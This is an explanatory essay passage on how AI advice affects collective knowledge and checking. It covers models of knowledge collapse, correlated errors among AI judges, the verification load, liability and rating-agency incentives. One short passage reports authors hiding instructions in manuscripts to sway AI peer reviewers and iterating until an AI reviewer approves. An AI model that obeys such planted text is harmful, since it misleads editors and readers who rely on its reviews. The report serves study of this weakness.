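Because too much accuracy reduces collective knowledge in this model, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can add random error to the AI's recommendations. Under the best such policy, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people learn for themselves and rebuild the stock, and then allows it with a permanent cap on its accuracy, which would be near 10% in the table's example. If the stock is already high enough, the regulator can skip the first step.

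The paper compares policies by their average result over an endless future, so what people lose during the moratorium doesn't affect the comparison. A government that cared about the people alive at the time might prefer a gentler policy.

The other remedy is to pool what people learn more widely, which always helps in the model. Wider pooling leads people to make more effort, because better general knowledge makes their own clues more useful. By contrast, the 50 analysts sharing findings about one claim checked less when sharing improved. The gains from pooling grow slowly with the size of the community. In the example, a community ten times as large can tolerate advice that adds 99% before its knowledge collapses, and one a hundred times as large can tolerate 163%.

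### Would people really stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that popular accounts turned a conditional result into a prediction that AI will destroy human knowledge. Their most basic objection to the model is that its two kinds of knowledge never change, so it counts the knowledge AI erodes but not any new skills people develop by working with AI. They also object that the collapse depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. It probably varies a great deal between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, liability and reputation, whatever AI can tell them.

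An elasticity of 4 is a very strong response, since halving the reward would cut effort by 94%. The experiments on paying people to check found mixed and often weak responses, which is slight evidence against the trap, but they are less informative about habits that form over years.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AI can also help people write up what they learn, so that less effort produces as much public knowledge. In an extension to their model, Acemoglu and colleagues include knowledge that AI generates without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still shrinks as AI's personal advice improves. They think AI is most likely to produce new knowledge where a computer can test the result, as in games and formal proofs.

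Kallel and El Louadi think false alarms about earlier technologies should lower our estimate of the danger from AI. Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and people had similar fears about printing and the internet. But Kallel and El Louadi concede that these earlier tools mostly stored and spread the results of reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are all alike. Real communities include experienced people who work to preserve and pass on knowledge, as grandmothers do in the anthropological research that gives the essay its title. Better AI advice doesn't remove their reason to make an effort, and even a few such people would keep the stock of collective knowledge above zero.

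How much the remaining experts would help depends on how much they contribute. Suppose that AI advice in the table's example became perfect and everybody else stopped learning. If the experts supplied 1% of what the whole community used to add in each period, people would always be right about their own situations but right about the general question only 38% of the time. They would therefore judge both correctly 38% of the time, down from 44.9% without AI. If the experts supplied 3%, the figure would be 47%, slightly better than without AI. So a small group of committed experts can change the conclusion, provided that their knowledge reaches everybody.

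Limiting accuracy would also be difficult in practice, because no developer gains by making its own product worse and a worldwide cap would be hard to define and enforce. Kallel and El Louadi therefore prefer to strengthen the institutions that collect and test knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories, which a single country can do on its own.

### When mistakes send people back to the source

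Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, reach a similar conclusion by considering revenue. Newspapers and other producers of information earn money, mainly from advertising, when people visit them. An AI system that answers questions from their articles reduces those visits. Producers then earn less and publish less, which later leaves less information for anyone to draw on, including the AI system.

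Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call AI errors a "natural brake" on this process. People who can't fully rely on an AI answer still consult the original source, and their visits fund new articles. As AI becomes more accurate and checks its own sources, people have less reason to visit. If the answers become reliable enough and everyone gets information this way, nobody has a reason to produce new information.

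The equations represent this only as a rise in the share of attention that intermediaries take. With the parameter values used for the paper's diagrams, the stock of information settles at 6.2 (in arbitrary units) when intermediaries take 20% of attention, at 5.0 when they take 40% and at 3.5 when they take half. If they take slightly more than half, the stock falls toward zero.

These numbers illustrate the argument and are not based on data. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, observes that the paper under discussion doesn't show how large the effects might be. Li also points out that news depends on attention much more than science does, because grants and patents pay for research even if few people visit the source.

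The brake may already have been weak in 2025, when people whose browsing data Pew analyzed hardly ever opened the sources cited in Google's AI summaries.

The model also shows how people who can recognise false stories protect those who can't. Suppose half the audience can tell true stories from false ones, and a false story costs half as much to produce as a true one. With the paper's numbers, producers publish only true stories. If AI lowers the cost of a false story to 40% of a true one, 56% of new stories are false. At that lower cost, all new stories would be true again if 60% of the audience could recognise false ones. The model assumes these people have their skill without any effort. Li suggests treating it instead as the result of checking that takes effort, which AI could make easier or harder.

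### Papers that nobody has time to check

AI also makes research papers easier to write, but someone still has to read them. In *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), readers can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Beforehand, they know only the author's reputation, which is the chance that the author's papers are correct.

Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct result, loses 2 from using a wrong one, and gives up 0.2 to check. Readers will then check only authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time. Below that range, a correct result is too unlikely to justify the check, and above it, errors are too rare. As the number of papers grows, readers' limited attention has to cover more of them, so each check means giving up more by not reading something else, and the range of authors worth checking narrows. The table uses the values behind Kuhle's diagrams, with authors'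 reputations spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Cost of a check | Ignored if right less than | Trusted if right more than | Wrong papers among those used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 8% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 67% | 17% |

In the last row, readers check almost nothing, and what happens to a paper depends only on who wrote it, so unknown authors go unread even when they are right. The model also treats reputations as fixed, but an established author whose papers nobody checks could become careless without losing reputation. The last column may therefore be too optimistic.

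None of this has to happen. If AI cuts the time to check a paper proportionally faster than it cuts the cost of writing one, the range widens again. With the values in Kuhle's diagrams, readers eventually check every paper if checking time falls twice as fast as the cost of writing.

### When a summary repeats one AI system's mistake

Readers who can't keep up may ask an AI system what most papers on a question conclude. This works well if the papers' mistakes are independent. Suppose 1,000 papers each reach the right answer with probability *q* = 80%. About 800 will be right, and the majority is almost certain to be correct.

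Now suppose that some of the authors do no independent work and simply adopt the answer of the same AI system, which happens to be wrong. If 350 do so, 650 independent papers remain and about 520 of them are right, which is still a majority. If 400 do so, only 480 papers are right and the summary is wrong. A majority summary fails once the share of papers that repeat the AI's answer is above

1 − 1/(2*q*),

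which is 37.5% for *q* = 80%. It is about 17% if independent papers are right 60% of the time, and it can never exceed 50%. Above the threshold, the summary is only as reliable as the AI. A more accurate AI system makes such failures rarer but doesn't raise the threshold, and when it is wrong, everyone who relies on the summary makes the same mistake.

Peer review by the same AI system makes this worse if the system tends to reject papers that disagree with it. Suppose it accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and a share *r* of the others. The threshold is then 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)). With *q* = 80% and *r* = 50%, it falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If *r* is below 25%, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when every paper is independent work. Kuhle proposes basing summaries on unreviewed preprints, which restores the 37.5% threshold but can't raise it further. Doing better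 would require identifying the papers that copied the AI's answer and giving them less weight.

### How fast should an AI system learn from its users?

An AI system that learns from what people believe also influences those beliefs. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026). In their model, each person starts with an equally good estimate of something unknown. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, until everyone agrees. Ideally they would agree on the simple average of the original estimates, but people listen mostly to their own group.

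Suppose two thirds of people belong to one group, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone outside it. Without AI, the majority's original estimates end up with 78% of the weight in the final consensus, instead of the 67% they should have based on the group's size.

Now suppose an AI system averages everyone's current estimates, giving the majority exactly two thirds of the weight, and reports the result back. Majority members give the AI's answer 5% of the weight in their own thinking, and minority members give it 90%. If the AI replaces its answer almost completely in each round, the majority's estimates end up with 86% of the weight, which is worse than without AI. Minority members have mostly given up their own estimates, so the AI soon has little but the majority's views to learn from. If the AI moves only 1% of the way towards current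 opinion in each round, the majority ends up with 68%, close to the ideal, because the AI's answer mostly reflects what people thought before it influenced them.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version for two groups with few links between them. If the AI updates faster than a certain speed, almost no choice of training weights improves on having no AI for all link patterns and degrees of reliance. If it updates more slowly, a range of weights improves on having no AI in all these cases. Even with fast updates, a developer who knew exactly how people were connected and how much each group relied on the AI could sometimes do well.

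They also compare one general system with several specialised ones, each trained on the people who know its subject. If those people also rely on it more than others do, the specialised systems make learning better in every subject than it would be with no AI. Replacing them with one general system makes learning worse in at least one subject.

Nobody in this model learns anything new after the first round, so a system that updates slowly never goes out of date. In the simulations by Collins and colleagues, where the world changed, very rare updates did harm. The advantage of slow updates therefore has to be weighed against the harm from outdated information.

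### What could test these models?

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The knowledge-collapse model predicts this kind of fall in public contributions. But the same conversations may have moved to private chats and company wikis, and people may have spent some of the time ChatGPT saved on harder problems whose solutions they do publish. We can't tell which of these happened from a decline on one site.

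Kallel and El Louadi propose studying organisations that adopt AI assistants at different times and measuring how much their staff contribute to shared code, documentation and public discussion. They would count people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less, because they expect the first group to matter more in a collapse. Even a good study wouldn't directly show whether the elasticity is above 4, because it would measure how contributions respond to AI, and the elasticity is about how effort responds to its reward.

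They also expect AI recommendations to get worse as public knowledge shrinks, and would count a failure to find this against the theory. That test doesn't apply to the original model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which the accuracy of personal advice stays fixed and the advice becomes useless only because people lose the general knowledge they need to apply it.

One model, from *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026), does use real data to set its numbers. It treats the ability to tell original research from recycled material as a stock that can itself run down. In the main simulation, this ability falls too low to repair about nine years before the quality of the research literature does, while ordinary measures of innovation still look healthy. Nguyen acknowledges that the data establish only the direction and rough timing of the changes, so the nine-year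 gap shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

In Nguyen's data, AI had modified an estimated 22.5% of computer science abstracts and 7.7% of mathematics abstracts on a major preprint server by September 2024. Those shares may well be higher now, but they measure wording, so they can't be compared directly with Kuhle's 37.5% threshold. A researcher who does independent work and uses AI to improve the English adds to the 22.5% without bringing the literature any closer to the threshold. To test the threshold, someone would have to take questions whose answers are now settled and count how many earlier papers had simply adopted the AI's answer.

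## Which arrangements raise the amount of checking?

Capping the accuracy of AI advice would get people to check more by giving them worse advice. Other arrangements don't change the advice. They change how much effort a check takes, what the checker gains from it, or what people believe about others' checks.

### Checks that a machine can run

Free-riding matters less when checks cost less. In a large group, the volunteer's dilemma leaves a residual error of about *c*/*L*, which is 2% when the analysts' check costs 2. If a program could do the check for 0.01, the residual error would fall to 0.01%, and all 50 analysts could run it separately for a total of only 0.5.

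Some checks already take that little work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu describe "easy verification", where testing a result takes far less work than understanding how the machine produced it. Their examples include mathematical proofs and protein structures. Software developers similarly benefit from automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers.

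A test can only find departures from what its author wrote down. Suppose a contract says that interest on a late payment runs from the due date, but an AI system writes a program that counts from the invoice date. A test based on the contract would catch the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code has nothing to compare it with and so checks the code against itself. Such a reviewer could easily approve the program despite the wrong start date. The analysts' claim has the same limitation, because a program can look up the supplier's debts only if somebody keeps an accurate ledger that it can read.

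The case for nearly free checks is mostly theoretical. People don't always use them. Bodishtianu and colleagues found that participants left about two free checks unused. A producer may also publish less evidence when its audience can check more easily.

### When the cheap checker is another AI

For claims that no program can test, the cheapest checker is often an AI system that looks for mistakes in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems to review. The best system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which add work because somebody has to look into each one. Errors in real papers may also be harder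 or easier to find than planted ones.

Pooling the reviews helped because the systems didn't all miss the same errors. How much pooling helps in general depends on how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

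Studies of newer models have found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

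Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and the models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

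*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For these three models, that is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 or so items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

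### What a second AI opinion is worth

Suppose an analyst asks a second AI system whether the supplier has overdue debts. Like the first, it is wrong 10% of the time, and asking it costs almost nothing. The analyst looks at the ledger, at a cost of 2, only if the two systems disagree. The table compares independent mistakes with mistakes correlated at 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues measured.

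| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Second system repeats the first one's mistake | 10% of the time | 60% of the time |
| The systems disagree | 18% of claims | 8% of claims |
| Chance that a claim is wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Analyst's expected loss per claim, including checks | 1.4 | 6.2 |

If the two systems make independent mistakes, the analyst expects to lose 1.4 per claim with the second system, less than the 2 it costs to check the ledger every time. When the systems agree, checking the ledger would be worth only 1.2, so the analyst is right to skip it.

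When the two systems' mistakes are correlated, the second system still helps, since relying on the first alone would cost 10. But the loss is three times what it costs to check every claim by hand. Looking at the ledger is worth 6.6 even when the two systems agree, but an analyst who doesn't know about the correlation will skip it. A cheap second opinion can therefore reduce the checking that would have found the error. The 0.56 figure comes from judging pairs of answers, and the correlation for questions about suppliers could be quite different.

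Some evidence suggests that leading models differ more than this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well three of them could tell whether a piece of work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. However, a low overlap doesn't establish independence. If overlap is the number of items two models both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, then independent models that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. If each were wrong only 10% of the time, they would overlap by about 5%, and 16% would be a sign of shared mistakes.

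An AI system seems to be a particularly poor judge of its own work. In experiments for *Verification Mirage* (2026), AI models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each model was and how hard each mistake was to spot.

Using a different model for the second review is a sensible precaution, but the gain may come from using a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by it and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the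 experiment can't show whether the gain came from using a different reviewer or a more capable one. A smaller, cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

Adding weaker models might give a panel more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the mistakes of leading models and those of small, freely available ones. But the small models made many more mistakes, and on one of the two sets of questions the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

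### When AI output grows faster than people can check it

Even if nobody free-rides, a smaller share of claims gets checked when output grows faster than the time available for checking. Suppose a firm's staff can check 100 claims a day. If its AI systems produce 200 claims a day, the staff can check half of them, but if the systems produce 2,000, the same amount of work covers only 5%.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that checking AI work will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. Computing power keeps making work cheaper to produce. In their model, the cost of checking that work is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, divided by the checker's experience. A reader can judge a short translation in minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a corporate strategy was sound. As AI takes over routine work, fewer junior staff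 gain the experience needed to check it, so checks get more expensive.

Companies will then be tempted to have AI check AI. The share of work recorded as checked may stay high while mistakes that both systems make go undetected, which Catalini, Hui and Wu call false confidence. This part of their theory is a sketch they plan to develop, and they don't test it on data.

Scholarly publishing provides some field evidence. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records. Studies link AI use to faster writing and more submissions, but judging whether a paper is sound still takes a lot of work. Authors have begun to target AI reviewers, and some public manuscripts contain hidden instructions to them. In controlled studies, researchers shifted AI reviewers' judgements without improving the evidence in the paper. An author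 who can query the same kind of reviewer in advance can keep rewriting until it approves. Wang and colleagues caution that there is much less evidence about how authors respond once conferences and journals introduce rules against these tactics.

### Selling the result

An analyst who checks the supplier gains 10, while the other 49 gain 490 between them. If she could sell her finding to each of them for 5, she would earn 245, enough to pay for a much more expensive investigation. This works only if buyers don't pass the finding on. Rewards for discovery also increase what the checker gains, provided they go only to true findings.

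Credit rating agencies sell checks on how likely companies and governments are to repay their bonds. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, and he and his competitors sold them to investors in manuals. In the early 1970s, the main agencies began charging the issuers of the bonds they rated.

One explanation is free-riding. The magazine Financial History (2015) reports that cheap photocopying let investors get ratings from each other instead of buying the agencies' books, and that charging issuers solved the problem. The timing fits, but nobody seems to have measured how many sales the agencies lost to copying.

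Regulation may also help explain why rating agencies came to charge issuers. From 1936, US banks couldn't buy bonds that the recognised manuals classed as speculative, so an issuer that wanted to sell to banks needed a good rating and had a reason to pay for one. *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, a blog post, quotes the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, who contrasts the period before the 1970s, when investors paid, with the period after regulators tied more of their rules to ratings. By about 2005, issuers provided roughly 90% of the agencies' revenue. But the regulator's official category of recognised agencies dates from 1975, and both Moody's and S&P had started charging issuers by then, so that rule may better explain why the practice lasted than why it began.

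Charging issuers solves the free-rider problem in one sense, because all investors can use a rating without paying for it. But it also gives the agency a reason to please the issuer it is checking, because the issuer could take its business to a competitor.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in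 interest at 1974 prices. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that the agencies charging issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, compared with agencies that charged investors. A contract with the issuer may give an agency access to private information. An agency can be slightly too generous and still get better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones, so both findings can be true. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither way of charging produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate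 than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones's survival also suggests that an agency can sell ratings to investors even when people can copy them. It updates its ratings more often than the other three agencies, which may help because copies soon go out of date.

The conflict of interest was probably more serious for the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. According to the Mercatus Center's history, the firms that created these securities made more profit when more of a security received higher ratings, so they were prepared to threaten to hire another agency. The law also weakened buyers' incentives, because a bank that needs a highly rated bond to satisfy a regulator has less reason to care whether the rating is right.

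An AI developer that pays for an audit of its own model is in the issuer's position. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it still needs the company's permission for internal access.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Liability can increase the private gain from checking by making someone pay for the harm that an unchecked error does to others. If a firm bears only a tenth of the losses from its errors, a check that prevents an expected loss of 10 is worth 1 to the firm, so it won't pay 2 for the check. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, firms' checking effort falls to zero as their share of the harm approaches zero, and making them bear all of the harm restores the best level of checking.

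The amount of checking also depends on whether the AI system's developer or its user is liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who receives advice from an AI system. Suppose a risky treatment is worth 10 to the doctor but causes 100 of harm to each of 30% of patients, while the safe treatment is worth nothing extra and harms nobody. The AI's advice is right if its information is sound and no better than a coin toss otherwise. A check costs 1 and exposes unsound information 70% of the time. A doctor who harms a patient also loses 50 in reputation, whoever pays the damages.

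The table applies their formulas to these numbers. It lists what the doctor does when the AI recommends the risky treatment.

| Chance that the AI's information is sound | If the doctor pays damages | If the developer pays damages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Uses the safe treatment | Uses the safe treatment |
| 17–48% | Uses the safe treatment | Checks the advice |
| 48–64% | Checks the advice | Checks the advice |
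| 64–94% | Checks the advice | Follows it unchecked |
| Above 94% | Follows it unchecked | Follows it unchecked |

Moving liability from the doctor to the developer ends checking when the system is fairly reliable but starts it when the system is unreliable. With an unreliable system, a liable doctor finds the risky treatment too dangerous even after a check, so they ignore the advice and have no reason to check it. A doctor who risks only their reputation is willing to consider the treatment but wants to check first. If the loss of reputation were below about 33, a doctor who isn't liable would never check.

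More reliable AI can also lead to more harm. If the doctor is liable and the chance of sound information rises from 94% to 95%, the doctor stops checking, and the chance of harming a patient rises from about 0.3% to 0.75%.

In the model, making users liable removes the developer's only reason to improve the system. Users can't see how much the developer has spent on accuracy, so it can't charge more for a better system and improves it only to avoid paying damages. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only when their checks are essential. Once the technology is accurate enough for checks to be unnecessary, making the developer liable improves it further.

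They also consider a rule that makes the developer liable if the expert checked the advice, and the expert liable otherwise. This rewards checking and still gives the developer a reason to improve the system, but a court must be able to tell whether the expert checked. Even then, a developer may spend less on accuracy if its users become better at finding errors.

These results are all theoretical. The count of court cases over invented citations can't test them, because it doesn't give a rate of checking.

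### What a "verified" mark leaves out

People can also check too little because they misjudge how much others have checked. Suppose the AI system's answer about the supplier carries a "verified" mark, and each check behind it catches 70% of errors. As in the earlier example, another check costs an analyst 2 and is worth 2.3 after one clean check, but only 0.7 after two independent clean checks.

Suppose the mark doesn't show how many checks there were, and the analyst thinks one and two are equally likely. The analyst then estimates a 2.1% chance of an error and values another check at 1.5, so the analyst skips it. Skipping it is a mistake if only one person has checked, and a record of the number of checks would prevent that mistake. The record should also list what each checker examined and against which source, because two checks by AI systems that share their mistakes may be worth little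 more than one.

A result of "no errors found" can mean that the review failed. An audit of the 900 review sessions in Song's experiment found 14 in which the AI reviewer had crashed, run out of time or produced unreadable output. The original scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing. In another set of reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song couldn't confirm that they were a model's unedited work and excluded the set. Both problems could be discovered only because there were detailed records.

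Catalini, Hui and Wu propose using digital signatures and tamper-evident logs to record which model and data produced an answer and who approved it. They expect buyers to pay more for work with such a record, though this is again a prediction from theory. A log can prove that someone approved an answer, but not that they checked it carefully.

Second inspectors tend to look less carefully when they can see a reliable first result, so publishing every result immediately has a drawback. A public record could instead show that a check has been done but withhold the result until an independent second checker has finished.

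Marking some claims also changes how people judge the unmarked ones. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues reported an *implied truth effect* in online experiments with several thousand Americans. When some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. Suppose 30% of headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine a tenth of all headlines and label the false ones they find. About 28% of the unlabelled headlines are then false. A reader who assumes that the fact-checkers examined half of all headlines would estimate about 18%.

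The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing label then suggested that nobody had checked the headline. The experiments measured what people believed and would share, so they don't directly show that labels reduce checking. But someone who wrongly thinks a claim has passed a check has less reason to check it.

Fuller records also take effort for the checker to write. If recording a check takes an effort of 1, the second check of the supplier takes 3 instead of 2. That check is worth only 2.3 to the analyst, who won't make it unless someone else pays for the record.
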